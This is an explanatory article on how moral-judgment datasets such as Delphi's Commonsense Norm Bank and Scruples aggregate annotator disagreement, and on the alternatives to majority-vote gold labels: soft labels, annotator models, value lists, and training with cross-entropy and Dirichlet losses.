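# Distributional and pluralistic labels in place of single moral verdicts

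## How a moral judgment becomes a single correct label

A moral-judgment dataset is a collection of short descriptions of conduct, each with a verdict such as "it's okay" or "it's wrong". Researchers use these datasets to train AI systems to predict what people would think of an action, and to test how often the systems' answers match people's. Each description is called an *item* and may be a situation, an action or a piece of text. The people who judge the items are *annotators*, often crowdworkers who do small paid tasks through sites such as Amazon Mechanical Turk. The dataset usually keeps one verdict per item, the *gold label*, which counts as the correct answer. Researchers train models to give this label, and a model's test score is the share of items on which it does.

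When people disagree about a moral question, dataset builders usually choose a single verdict by majority vote. Several annotators judge each item, and the most common answer becomes the gold label. If $n_i(k)$ annotators give item $i$ the answer $k$, the gold label is the $k$ for which $n_i(k)$ is largest. This is the simplest *aggregation rule*, a rule that turns many judgments into one answer. Distributional and pluralistic labels are alternatives that keep some of the information about disagreement that the vote discards.

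### Delphi and the Commonsense Norm Bank

Delphi is a language model that researchers at the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington trained to predict moral judgments. It responds to "helping a friend" with "it's good" and to "helping a friend spread fake news" with "it's bad". The public had sent more than four million queries to the online demo by the time Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021) described the project in *Can Machines Learn Morality?*. Delphi was trained on the Commonsense Norm Bank, which *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) describes as a textbook of 1.7 million crowdsourced moral judgments.

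The team took those judgments from existing datasets and converted them into one question-and-answer format, a compilation that *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?* (2022) describes as semi-automatic. The largest source, Social Chemistry, contains rules of thumb that crowdworkers wrote after reading situations from Reddit forums, an advice column and a collection of short stories. Each rule joins a judgment ("it's rude") to an action ("running the blender at 5am"). For another source, Moral Stories, crowdworkers started from a norm and wrote one action that follows it and one that breaks it, so the labels "good" and "bad" are set by the writing task rather than by a vote.

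Several of the 1.7 million examples can come from a single judgment, because the team also turned actions into questions, added context to them and reversed some of the rules. For example, they reversed "it is kind to protect the feelings of others" to make a second example, "it is rude to protect the feelings of others", with the answer "no, it is kind".

The Norm Bank takes its moral judgments unchanged from its sources. The team used majority voting later, to check Delphi's answers. For each of 1,000 randomly sampled test examples, three crowdworkers rated whether Delphi's free-text answer was plausible, and the majority decided. Delphi's headline accuracy of 92.8% is based on these ratings. *A Word on Machine Ethics* (Talat, Blix and colleagues, 2021) mentions the three annotations and the simple majority in its account of the Norm Bank, but the crowdworkers voted on the model's output.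 An evaluator can find an answer plausible without agreeing with it, so even a unanimous vote is weaker evidence of moral agreement than three people making the same moral judgment.

Much of the disagreement was already gone by then. ETHICS, another of the sources, by design uses only scenarios that do not divide people, and leaves out topics such as mercy killing and capital punishment. Scoring removed more of the disagreement. Delphi classes actions as positive, negative or "discretionary", meaning that the choice is up to the individual. Its three-way answers matched the labels for free-form situations 80.4% of the time. When Jiang and colleagues merged "discretionary" with "positive", agreement rose to 93.5%. They merged the two because the line between a good act and a merely permissible one is often blurry (their example is eating apples). But "you should" and "it's up to you" are different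 moral views, and the two-way score does not distinguish them.

For Delphi+, a later and improved model, the same team had at least three annotators correct Delphi's answer to each of 78,131 queries from the public demo, and kept the differing answers in the training data.

### What the vote removes

Suppose ten annotators judge two items. All ten call the first "acceptable", while six call the second "acceptable" and four call it "wrong". Both items get the gold label "acceptable". A model that answers "acceptable" for both gets full marks, although four of the ten annotators disagree with its second answer. A model that answers "wrong" loses as much on the second item, where four annotators agree with it, as on the first, where none do.

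Three annotators make things worse, because a panel that small often misrepresents the people it came from. If a share $p$ of a population judges an act acceptable, and three annotators come from it at random, the chance that the majority says "acceptable" is

$$p^3 + 3p^2(1-p).$$

When people split 60 to 40 on an act, a majority vote of three randomly chosen annotators makes the minority's view the gold label about 35% of the time. All three annotators agree 28% of the time, so more than a quarter of such items would look uncontested even to someone who read the individual votes.

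The same formula also provides the best argument for voting. If everyone would agree on an item when paying attention, but each annotator slips one time in ten, then $p = 0.9$ and the majority of three annotators is right 97.2% of the time, compared with 90% for a single annotator. Whether voting improves or damages a dataset depends on why the annotators disagreed.

### Error, wording and moral difference

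*Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026) surveys how language researchers handle disagreement among annotators. It traces disagreement to the data, the task and the annotators, and separates random variation from systematic variation that a model could learn. For moral items, three causes matter most.

Careless error is the familiar one. An annotator is tired, misreads a "not", or clicks quickly because the task pays by the piece. Xu and Jurgens cite an experiment in which annotators gave inconsistent responses about 25% of the time across four language tasks. Error of this kind is noise in the strict sense: it reflects nothing stable about the item or the person, and independent slips tend to cancel as more people judge. (Not all of that 25% need be carelessness. Someone who is torn over a hard case may honestly answer differently on different days.)

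Annotators can also disagree because an item is unclear. One of Delphi's comparison items was "stabbing someone with a cheeseburger", and Talat and colleagues point out that the cheeseburger may be either the weapon or something the victim has. Two annotators with identical morals could answer differently because they are judging different acts. Talat and colleagues give a subtler example in "should I do my homework?", where the answer may depend on what the person wants, on their goals or on the rules, and only the last makes it an ethical question. This kind of disagreement reveals a defect in the item, which is fixed by rewriting the item or dividing it into two, not by hiring more annotators.

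The remaining disagreement comes from real differences in moral view, where annotators read the item the same way, think about it, and still disagree. Xu and Jurgens cite evidence that moral values influence judgments of offensiveness more strongly than geographic or cultural background does. Adding annotators only measures this kind of split more precisely. If the population divides 60 to 40, a thousand annotators will divide roughly 60 to 40 as well, and a majority vote will treat the smaller group's judgment as a mistake.

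Of the three causes of disagreement, only careless error is noise, but a researcher cannot tell from the vote count alone which cause produced a split. Nine votes against one is equally consistent with everyone agreeing and a tenth of annotators slipping, or with a tenth of people holding a considered minority view. To tell these apart, a researcher needs a second answer from the same person, a reason in the person's own words, or a check on whether the dissenters on one item also dissent together on related ones. The causes also mix, since an ambiguous sentence can divide annotators along group lines because people of different backgrounds tend to read it differently.

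### Descriptive claims, normative claims and plural values

Here, a *descriptive claim* is about what people judge to be right, while a *normative claim* is about what is right or what someone ought to do. Jiang and colleagues illustrate the difference with "people think abandoning babies is bad" and "abandoning babies is bad". A survey can establish the first claim, but establishing the second also requires an argument for why people's opinion should settle the matter. Social scientists also use "normative" for whatever most people do, which can be confusing because common behavior isn't necessarily right. Smoking in enclosed spaces, for example, was once normal in much of the world even though it was harmful.

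A gold label tends to start as a description ("two of these three annotators said it was wrong") and end as an answer key, so that a model whose output matches the third annotator's judgment is marked wrong. Delphi's designers partly concede this. They call their approach descriptive, but they list the majority-vote gold standard in their test set among the *prescriptive* (their word for normative) constraints they used. Whether the model as a whole remains descriptive is disputed.

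A vote can also hide a conflict within each annotator. *Value pluralism* is the philosophical view that there are several basic values that can't be reduced to a single one. Honesty and kindness, for example, may both matter, with no common unit for comparing them. Jiang and colleagues give the case of lying to protect a loved one's feelings, where "it is wrong to lie" conflicts with "it is wrong to hurt your loved ones".

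Pluralism is easy to confuse with relativism, the view that a moral judgment is true or false only relative to the standards of some person or culture. A pluralist can hold that the kind lie is right for anyone, anywhere, and that telling it still sacrifices something of value. A relativist can hold that each culture has exactly one supreme value, which differs between cultures. Vote counts offer only limited help in deciding between these views. Four dissenters out of ten do not prove relativism, since either the four or the six may be mistaken. All ten may also accept the lie while each feels that honesty counts against it, and even a full record of the votes would not show this conflict.

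### The ground-truth problem

In machine learning, "ground truth" means the facts used to check a prediction. Talat and colleagues recall a contest, reported by Francis Galton in 1907, in which people guessed the weight of an ox and the average guess was very close to the real figure. Anyone could check that average by weighing the ox, but moral items have no comparable check. Someone who believes in objective moral truth might still hope that the average of many judgments moves towards it, but this works only if the errors are independent enough to cancel out, and a prejudice that most annotators share will not.

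The *ground-truth problem* is the question of what, if anything, entitles a moral label to count as the correct answer. It is really four questions, and progress on one of them can look like progress on all:

1. **Is the judgment measured well?** Annotators have to understand the item and answer the question the researcher meant to ask. Delphi's answer to "drinking soy milk if I'm allergic to soy" was "it's bad", which Talat and colleagues reasonably take for a remark about health and not about morals.
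2. **Is disagreement preserved?** A dataset may keep the individual answers, keep only their shares, or keep the winner alone.
3. **Whose judgments are they?** The *reference population* is the set of people whose judgments the labels are meant to represent. For the Norm Bank, Jiang and colleagues acknowledge, the people who actually answered were mainly educated, white crowdworkers in the United States.
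4. **Why should these judgments guide action?** The Norm Bank's creators released it as a record of what particular people judged, without necessarily endorsing those judgments as correct.

The questions are largely independent. A researcher could do well on the first three by interviewing a perfect random sample of a country, wording every item flawlessly and publishing every answer. This would not help answer the fourth, because the result would still only describe what the country thinks.

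### One kind lie under five labels

Researchers have developed four main alternatives to the gold label. The first, a *soft label*, records the distribution of judgments by giving each possible answer a probability, usually the share of annotators who chose it. The second, an *annotator model*, predicts how a particular annotator would judge an item, which keeps annotators distinct even if they never judged the same items. The third lists the values that bear on an action and whether each supports or opposes it, before any verdict is given. The dataset ValuePrism takes this form. The fourth, *cultural conditioning*, ties the expected judgment to a named country or culture. Delphi does a little of this when the user supplies the place, labeling a kiss on the cheek as a greeting "normal" in France and "rude" in Vietnam.

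In the invented answers below, six out of ten annotators find this item acceptable: "telling a friend you liked her speech when you did not, to spare her feelings".

| Kind of label | What the dataset or model would give for the lie |
|---|---|
| Gold label | Acceptable |
| Soft label | Acceptable 0.6, wrong 0.4 |
| Annotator model | Annotator 3 would say "wrong"; annotator 8 would say "acceptable" |
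| List of values | Kindness supports the lie; honesty opposes it; the friend's interest in improving opposes it |
| Cultural conditioning | In country A, ordinary politeness; in country B, a breach of trust between friends |

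## Collecting judgments without merging them

Before recording a soft label of 0.6 "acceptable" for the lie about the speech, a researcher has to decide whom to ask, which acts to ask about, what answers to offer, how many times to ask, and whose answers to throw out. Any of these decisions can change the 0.6, even if nobody ever takes a majority vote.

### People, items and answer options

*Position* (Kierans, Dutt and colleagues, 2026) expresses the quantity to be measured as $P(j \mid q, \pi)$, the probability that a member of population $\pi$ gives judgment $j$ on moral question $q$. Every dataset has a reference population $\pi$, whether or not its makers chose it. For example, *SCRUPLES* (Lourie, Le Bras and Choi, 2021) collects real-life moral anecdotes from a Reddit forum where people describe something they did and ask whether they were in the wrong. It takes its judgments from the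 comments, so $\pi$ is roughly the people who read the forum and cared enough about the story to reply. That group probably differs between a story about a wedding and one about a door-to-door salesman, so two soft labels in the same corpus may describe different populations.

Recruiting annotators directly gives more control, but training can change how they answer. The 27 annotators of *The Moral Foundations Reddit Corpus* (2022) were undergraduate research assistants with two months of training in a psychological theory of basic moral concerns. Early on, they discussed their disagreements and sometimes changed labels as a result. The paper warns that pushing for agreement can inflate it by suppressing real variation in moral sentiment. The researchers told annotators to aim for consistency without ignoring their own beliefs. This is sensible advice, but it's hard to know how well anyone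 can follow it.

How much annotators disagree depends largely on which items they are given. ETHICS excludes divisive scenarios. For the Scruples Dilemmas, a companion set in which annotators choose the less ethical of two actions, Lourie and colleagues paired actions at random. One pair compares telling a mother and grandmother to keep their toddler quiet in the library with putting parsley on a roommate's scrambled eggs, and all five annotators judged the library request less ethical. A finding such as "annotators agree on 80% of moral questions" therefore depends as much on the list of questions as on the annotators.

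Offering too few answer options can also merge different judgments. Commenters on the Reddit forum can blame the post's author, the other party, everybody or nobody, or ask for more information. In the development set (a portion held out for tuning models), they blamed the other party in 54.4% of judgments and the author in 29.8%, perhaps partly because the author tells the story. They blamed nobody in 8.9% and everybody in 4.8%. If the only choices were "the author was wrong" and "the author was not wrong", a vote for "nobody" would look the same as a vote against the other party, and commenters who wanted more information (2.1% of judgments) would have to guess.

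Xu and Jurgens cite evidence that answers vary more on finer scales than with two-way labels, and that fatigue and question order also shift answers. Some of the extra spread on a seven-point scale comes from people who hold the same view but use the numbers differently.

### How many votes a share needs

Suppose a share $p$ of the reference population finds an act acceptable, and $n$ randomly chosen people each give one answer. The recorded share has a standard error of

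$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}},$$

which is largest when the population is evenly split. The last column below gives the chance that an evenly split population produces a recorded split of 60 to 40 or wider, in either direction.

| Votes per item | Standard error at an even split | Chance of 60–40 or wider |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.22 | 100% |
| 8 | 0.18 | 73% |
| 20 | 0.11 | 50% |
| 50 | 0.07 | 20% |
| 100 | 0.05 | 6% |

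The 100% is correct because five votes can't divide evenly, and the closest possible result is three to two. Lourie and colleagues collected five votes for each pair in the Dilemmas, and five more for each pair in the development and test sets. The anecdotes have a median of eight votes. The mean is about 19 because a minority of stories attracted far more comments. For a typical anecdote, a recorded 60 to 40 split is weak evidence that the community leans either way. Reducing the 95% margin of error to five percentage points would take nearly 400 votes on each item.

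Small panels also understate disagreement on average. One measure of disagreement is the chance that two randomly chosen people differ, $2p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the share of people who choose one of two verdicts. When a researcher calculates this from the share recorded in a panel of $n$ people, the expected result is $(1 - 1/n)$ times the true value. This is 20% too low with five votes and 1% too low with 100.

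All of this assumes that people answer independently. Lourie and colleagues counted only comments that reply directly to the post, partly for this reason, but commenters can still read other comments first. If every pair of votes on an item had a correlation of 0.1, the variance would grow by a factor of $1 + 0.1(n-1)$, and eight votes would have a standard error of 0.23, slightly larger than that of five independent votes.

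The number of judgments needed per item depends on their purpose. In *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*, Kohli (2026) used a dataset of textual inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, with 100 judgments per item. Kohli trained models on random subsets of 3 to 100 judgments per item. With about ten, the models achieved 87–95% of the possible improvement in matching the human distribution. Learning which items divide people took about 20 to 50. These figures describe the predictions of a model that can average out errors over 2,179 training items, so they don't show that ten judgments are enough to reliably estimate how people split on a single item.

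Other estimates are similar. *Are we chasing ghosts?* (2026) estimates that measuring polarization between groups of annotators takes about 20 annotators per item, and that adding more helps little. In the simulations of *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024), comparing two models by their average error took at least 25 raters per item, even with 1,000 items. Kohli notes that most benchmarks collect three to five ratings per item.

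A budget for 5,000 judgments can cover 1,000 acts with five judgments each, or 50 acts with 100 each. Five per act may be enough for training a model, but describing what people think about a particular act requires something closer to 100.

### Filtering by agreement

Keeping every vote means keeping careless ones, so researchers commonly score workers by how well their answers fit everyone else's. Lourie and colleagues used one such method, Multi-Annotator Competence Estimation (MACE), to vet the workers for the Dilemmas.

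Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Quality and Variation*, explain how MACE works. Each item $i$ has one true label $T_i$, which nobody observes. Each annotator $j$ has a competence $\theta_j$, the probability of giving that true label. Otherwise the annotator is "spamming", and chooses label $k$ with probability $\zeta_{jk}$, a personal habit that has nothing to do with the item. The chance of seeing answer $k$ when the true label is $t$ is therefore

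$$P(A_{ij} = k \mid T_i = t) = \theta_j \mathbf{1}[k = t] + (1 - \theta_j)\,\zeta_{jk},$$

where $\mathbf{1}[k=t]$ is 1 if the answer matches the true label and 0 if not. A program estimates the true labels, competences and habits together from the recorded answers.

The formula has no term for someone who reads carefully and disagrees. For example, the estimated true labels for 100 items might follow the majority, with 60 "acceptable" and 40 "wrong". A stricter annotator labels all 40 of the "wrong" items "wrong", along with 15 of the 60 "acceptable" ones. The formula fits her answers perfectly with a competence of 0.75 and a habit of clicking "wrong" the rest of the time. A worker who read three quarters of the items, agreed with the majority on those and clicked "wrong" on the rest would get the same score.

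To test such filters, Fleisig and colleagues needed datasets that kept the answers of workers identified as careless by other means. They found two among the 22 they considered. One contains ratings of harmful language by 123 people, 19 of them flagged as spammers, and the other is a survey of 207 Mechanical Turk workers, 40 of them flagged. They then scored the workers using MACE, a second method called CrowdTruth, and average pairwise agreement, and removed the lowest scorers under each.

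Filtering worked best when it removed very few people. On the harmful-language ratings, MACE and pairwise agreement identified spammers most accurately when they removed only the lowest-scoring 2–4% of workers. On the survey, no filter was more accurate than assuming there were no spammers. Once the filters removed more than about 5%, the average answers moved away from those of the genuine annotators, and the spread of opinion usually shrank, most of all with CrowdTruth.

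The filters did badly because most real spammers answered much like everyone else, and the ones who stood out were less random than genuine annotators because they tended to repeat the same answer. Someone who always clicks the most common option agrees with more people than a thoughtful dissenter does. The evidence is limited to two datasets, neither of them a collection of moral verdicts, and some of the flags may be wrong. But one would expect sincere dissent on moral items, so the problem seems unlikely to be milder there.

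Researchers can catch carelessness without looking at anyone's moral views. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, a study of who should receive a donated kidney, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) included patients who would lose years of life from the transplant, and discarded any session in which a participant chose one of them. Changes in labelling over time can also reveal carelessness. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) reports that annotators of political text in Setswana confused "negative" with "neutral" at a steady rate throughout, apparently because the language was indirect. In later batches, confusion rose across all pairs of labels, which suggests that people were labelling without paying attention.

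### Asking annotators to check their own answers

A more direct way to find errors is to show people their answers again and ask whether they stand by them. *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) did this for textual inference, not for moral judgments. Four annotators gave each of 500 items one or more labels and wrote a one-sentence explanation for each label, which produced 1,933 label-explanation pairs. At least a month later, the same four people saw all the pairs without names, including their own, and judged whether each explanation made sense for its label, giving 7,732 judgments in total.

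Weber-Genzel and colleagues count a label as an error if nobody who gave it still accepts their own explanation for it. Any other label is legitimate variation, even if only one person chose it. For one item, annotators judged whether newspaper preprints "can cost as much as $5", given that the price might be as low as 5 or 6 cents. One annotator answered yes and explained, "5 dollars for a piece of newspaper". All four annotators rejected this explanation on the second reading, including the one who wrote it, who had presumably misread the text.

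Another annotator said that the text contradicts the $5 claim because it gives the price as 5 or 6 cents. This annotator later withdrew the explanation, but two of the other three found it valid. The reading therefore counts as an error if the annotator who wrote the explanation decides, and as legitimate if a majority of the other three decides. Overall, annotators stood by 88.6% of their own pairs, while their colleagues approved 82.8%.

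Agreement on the labels, on a scale where 1 is perfect, was 0.35 at first. It rose to 0.50 after annotators checked their own labels and to 0.69 with their colleagues' check. The higher figure is not obviously better, because letting colleagues decide brings back MACE's problem that a lone dissenter can lose to the majority. After the annotators' own check, items still had an average of 1.5 different labels each. Much of the disagreement was therefore not error in the annotators' own judgment, though the items came from a collection already known to divide people.

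Moral annotators could explain and re-judge their verdicts in the same way, since nothing in the procedure is specific to inference. The result would be harder to interpret, because someone who drops a moral verdict after reading three other people's reasons may have spotted a slip or been persuaded, and VariErr's definition counts both as errors. Asking people to re-judge before they see anyone else's reasons would help distinguish the two.

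### The same person, a week later

In the cases so far, each annotator has had a settled view that a single answer may or may not capture. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, asked 288 people to consider six dilemmas in which someone could sacrifice one person to save five, and to rate each act on a scale from 1 ("definitely should do it") to 7 ("definitely should not do it"). They rated the same acts again six to eight days later. Between the two sessions, 49% of the ratings changed, and 14% crossed the midpoint of the scale.

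The difference between those figures depends on the answer scale. A dataset that kept the seven-point ratings would show many small changes that a two-way label would hide. But one in seven ratings changed sides, and the choice of scale can't account for that.

*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger study of kidney allocation. In each session, participants chose between two hypothetical patients 60 times. Six of the comparisons appeared twice in every session, in shuffled order so that people would not recognize them. Among the 404 people who completed at least three sessions, answers to the same comparison changed about 6–20% of the time on average. Changes were least common where seven of the eight listed facts favoured the same patient. In the earlier study by Boerstler and colleagues, participants were more than 99% consistent on comparisons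 that hardly anyone disputed, but only 86–88% consistent on controversial ones. People seem to be least consistent on controversial items, where soft labels are supposed to be useful.

This changes what a soft label means. Let $q$ be the probability that a particular person gives the answer "A" on a random occasion, and let $\bar q$ be its average over the population. Then

$$\bar q(1-\bar q) = \operatorname{Var}(q) + \mathbb{E}[q(1-q)].$$

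The left side is the total disagreement, the first term on the right is disagreement between people, and the last is variation within each person's own answers. If each person answers only once, we can measure only the total. An even split could then come from two groups with firm opposing views or from people who are each undecided.

Asking people the same question more than once can separate disagreement between people from inconsistency within one person. In one controversial comparison from Boerstler and colleagues, 63% of answers favoured patient A, so two answers from different people would differ about 47% of the time. On average, participants gave their own more frequent answer 86% of the time. A rough calculation from this average and its spread suggests that two answers from the same person would differ about 20% of the time. By this estimate, over two fifths of the disagreement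 on that comparison came from people changing their own answers, so the 63 to 37 split does not show the sizes of two camps.

Whether to treat this wavering as noise is partly a moral question. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong see no problem when someone changes their mind for a reason, but argue that arbitrary reversals undermine trust in a judgment at least as much as disagreement between equally competent people does. Keswani and colleagues found that choices were less stable when comparisons were harder and deliberation was longer, and concluded that the instability is not just random noise. That conclusion seems a little hasty, because someone choosing with a bit of randomness would also change their answer most often when two patients were nearly tied. Keswani and colleagues also found that some participants relied on fewer facts about the patients as the sessions went on. These participants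 may have been getting tired or working out what they cared about, and the researchers accept that choices alone can't settle which.

These numbers are limited evidence because the participants were laypeople making hypothetical choices over days, not years, and only 404 of the 1,410 who started remained. Unstable choices also don't necessarily mean unstable values. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (2024) separates preferences over actions from preferences over values, such as putting equality before efficiency. Someone could keep the same value while repeatedly changing their mind about which patient it favours.

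Dataset builders should treat each answer as a sample of what that person might say. Having even some annotators label some items again would show how much of the recorded disagreement comes from people changing their own answers.

### What goes into the record

Much of this is possible only if the dataset keeps individual answers and notes who gave them. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes a shared format for four datasets in a competition on learning with disagreements. Each item's record contains the text, each annotator's identifier and unmerged answer, and the majority and soft labels. A separate file gives the annotators' age and gender and, for some datasets, their nationality, ethnicity, education or employment. Anyone who later wants to weight groups differently will need this information.

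In one example, four annotators rated how sarcastic a reply of "hi" was on a six-point scale, and answered 1, 3, 1 and 2. The soft label calculated from these answers gives 0.5 to a rating of 1 and 0.25 each to 2 and 3, but it doesn't show which annotator gave which rating. The Scruples anecdotes come with vote tallies, which are enough to calculate a soft label and its standard error, but not to check whether the people who dissented on one story also dissented together on similar ones.

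The shared format is a good minimum, but it could usefully include the date of each answer, the time it took, any repeat answers and any filter applied. Only two of the four datasets come with the annotators' explanations. Answers that a filter rejects are also worth keeping, because without them nobody can check whether the filter removed careless workers or sincere dissenters. When Fleisig and colleagues asked other researchers for unfiltered data, they found that the spammers' responses had often been lost.

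## Training a model on the distribution of judgments

Most classifiers give a probability for every possible answer, so a researcher can train one on soft labels by changing little except the target. Evaluating the model is harder, because the recorded shares are estimates from only a few votes.

### From counts to a loss

If $n_i(k)$ of the $N_i$ annotators who judged item $i$ gave the answer $k$, the soft label gives that answer the probability $p_{ik} = n_i(k)/N_i$. The model gives it a probability $q_{ik}$. During training, a program repeatedly adjusts the model to reduce a *loss*, a number that measures how far the predictions are from the target. The usual loss for soft labels is cross-entropy:

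$$H(p_i, q_i) = -\sum_k p_{ik} \log q_{ik},$$

where log is the natural logarithm. A gold label is the special case in which one answer has a probability of 1 and the others have 0. The loss is then just $-\log q$ for the winning answer.

Six out of ten annotators found the lie about the speech acceptable. When a model is trained on this distribution, its loss is lowest if it gives "acceptable" a probability of 0.6, at $0.6 \times 0.511 + 0.4 \times 0.916 \approx 0.67$. If it gives 0.9 instead, the loss rises to $0.6 \times 0.105 + 0.4 \times 2.303 \approx 0.98$. With the gold label "acceptable", the same two predictions have losses of 0.51 and 0.11, and the loss keeps falling towards zero as the prediction approaches 1, so the model learns to be nearly certain despite the split among annotators.

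A classifier calculates a raw score for each answer and converts the scores into probabilities, usually with softmax. The slope of the loss with respect to an answer's raw score is $q - p$, where $q$ is the predicted probability and $p$ is the probability in the label. With the soft label, $p$ is 0.6 for "acceptable", so training raises that answer's score when $q$ is below 0.6 and lowers it when $q$ is above. With the gold label, $p$ is 1, so the slope is negative whenever $q$ is below 1, and training keeps raising the score.

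Even a perfect prediction has a cross-entropy of 0.67 in this example. Cross-entropy is the sum of the soft label's entropy, which measures how spread out the annotators' answers are, and the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the prediction matches the soft label exactly. The model can reduce only the KL divergence, which is 0 for the prediction of 0.6 and 0.31 for the prediction of 0.9.

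A researcher can also train a model on one vote at a time. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh (2026), in *Same Target, Different Basins*, prove that drawing one vote at random for each item on each pass through the data gives the same loss on average as the soft label. The model would see the lie labelled "acceptable" about 60% of the time and "wrong" about 40% of the time, and would settle near 0.6. Single votes can therefore teach a model about disagreement, as long as nobody replaces them with the majority's answer first.

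### Scruples

Lourie and colleagues applied this idea to moral judgments early on. Their dataset, Scruples, contains 32,766 anecdotes and 626,714 judgments from posts on a Reddit forum from late 2018 and early 2019. Commenters on the forum write a standard abbreviation for their verdict, so a program can count the votes. In one anecdote, someone closed the door on a salesperson before he could speak, and all seven commenters blamed the salesperson. The model reads an anecdote's title and text and predicts how the community divides among the forum's five verdicts.

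The researchers trained two language models, BERT and RoBERTa, on 27,766 of the anecdotes, and separately on the Dilemmas, the companion set of paired actions. The table shows results on the test sets. Lower cross-entropy is better. F1 measures how well the model's top answer matches the most common human answer, giving each possible answer equal weight. It ranges from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

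| Predictor | Anecdotes: cross-entropy | Anecdotes: F1 | Dilemmas: cross-entropy | Dilemmas: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal probability for every answer | 1.609 | – | 0.693 | – |
| BERT, majority labels | 1.086 | 0.216 | 0.606 | 0.720 |
| BERT, all votes (Dirichlet) | 1.063 | 0.259 | 0.593 | 0.737 |
| RoBERTa, majority labels | 1.046 | 0.305 | 0.577 | 0.746 |
| RoBERTa, all votes (Dirichlet) | 1.030 | 0.302 | 0.566 | 0.783 |
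| Human performance | – | 0.490 | – | 0.804 |
| Estimated best possible | 0.742 | 0.707 | 0.498 | 0.846 |

The best model comes close to human performance on the Dilemmas, but no model does on the Anecdotes. Lourie and colleagues think the models struggled more with following complicated stories than with basic moral judgment. This fits the difference between the two columns, but the tasks also differ in the number of answers and the source of the votes.

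Comparing the anecdote scores with the 1.609 of a uniform guess makes them look stronger than they are. Commenters blame the other party more than half the time, so a predictor could do fairly well without reading the stories. If it always gave the overall shares of the five answers, its cross-entropy would be roughly 1.13, assuming that the shares are similar when each story counts equally. By this rough calculation, the best RoBERTa models closed only about a quarter of the gap between that predictor's score and the estimated best score. The paper's own predictor of this kind is a much weaker baseline because it scores no better than a uniform guess after a calibration step.

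The gain from keeping the votes is also small. On the development set, replacing majority labels with soft labels improved RoBERTa's cross-entropy from 1.043 to 1.027 and BERT's from 1.081 to 1.053. The researchers had calibrated every model by dividing its raw scores by a constant chosen to improve its probabilities on the same set. This probably corrected much of the overconfidence that majority labels cause, so the comparison mainly shows what soft labels add beyond a general reduction in confidence.

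They also tried treating every vote as a separate training example, which gives heavily discussed stories more weight because some anecdotes have thousands more votes than others. With this method, RoBERTa scored 1.045 on the Anecdotes, slightly worse than with majority labels. On the Dilemmas, where every pair has the same number of votes, separate votes and soft labels are equivalent, but BERT still scored 0.598 with separate votes and 0.594 with soft labels, a difference that must come from tuning or chance. The improvement over majority labels on the Dilemmas was not much larger, at 0.010 for BERT and 0.008 for RoBERTa, so it is only suggestive.

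### Estimating the best possible score

No model can reach a cross-entropy of zero on items where people disagree, so researchers need to estimate how low the score can go. Lourie and colleagues estimate the score of an "oracle" that is given the true share $p_{ij}$ of the community who would choose answer $j$ for story $i$, but not who happened to comment. They call this estimate BEST, for Bayesian Estimated Score Terminus.

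The researchers first treat the counts for a story, $Y_i$, as the result of $N_i$ independent draws from the true shares, which makes the counts multinomial. Since the true shares are unknown, they assume the shares vary from story to story according to a Dirichlet distribution, a distribution over sets of shares that add up to 1. It has one positive parameter $\alpha_j$ for each answer. They choose the parameters $\hat\alpha$ that make the recorded counts for all the stories most probable.

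For a single story, combining this prior with the recorded votes gives another Dirichlet distribution, with parameters $\hat\alpha_j + Y_{ij}$. This describes which true shares are plausible given the votes. The estimate is the oracle's expected score over those possibilities, averaged over $M$ stories:

$$s = -\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\sum_{j}\frac{Y_{ij}}{N_i}\,\mathbb{E}[\log p_{ij}],$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the plausible true shares for that story.

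For the lie about the speech, the formula gives about 0.72 with a prior that treats every split as equally likely. A prediction that copied the recorded votes would score 0.67. The oracle is expected to do slightly worse than that because the votes of ten people rarely match the split in their population exactly.

In simulations based on the anecdotes, the estimate of the oracle's cross-entropy was off by 0.1%, or by 1.1% with only three votes per item. The simulations varied the number of votes and the shape of the prior, but the real votes may violate a different assumption, that commenters answer independently. If commenters copy one another, the recorded votes will be more lopsided than their private opinions. The fitted prior will then exaggerate how much people agree, and the estimate of 0.742 will be too low.

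The oracle also has information that a model lacks. A story may leave out whatever made its particular group of commenters lenient, so a model that reads only the text may not be able to close the whole gap between 1.03 and 0.742.

### Doubt about the split

An ordinary classifier's softmax can give "acceptable" a probability of 0.6 for two very different reasons. The model may have learned from good evidence that people split 60 to 40, or it may have learned that people nearly all agree on acts like this one without learning which judgment they share.

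Lourie and colleagues separate the two by changing the last step of the model. They turn each raw score $z_j$ into a positive number $\alpha_j = e^{z_j}$ and use these numbers as the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution over the possible splits. For an item with $N$ votes, the probability of the counts $Y_1, \dots, Y_K$ is then

$$P(Y \mid \alpha) = \frac{\Gamma(N+1)\,\Gamma(\alpha_0)}{\Gamma(N+\alpha_0)} \prod_{j=1}^{K} \frac{\Gamma(Y_j+\alpha_j)}{\Gamma(Y_j+1)\,\Gamma(\alpha_j)}, \qquad \alpha_0 = \sum_{j=1}^{K} \alpha_j.$$

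Here $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to numbers that aren't whole, with $\Gamma(n+1) = n!$ for whole numbers. The loss is the negative logarithm of this probability. The average predicted share for answer $j$ is $\alpha_j/\alpha_0$, the same as softmax would give. The total $\alpha_0$, which softmax doesn't provide, measures how sure the model is about the split.

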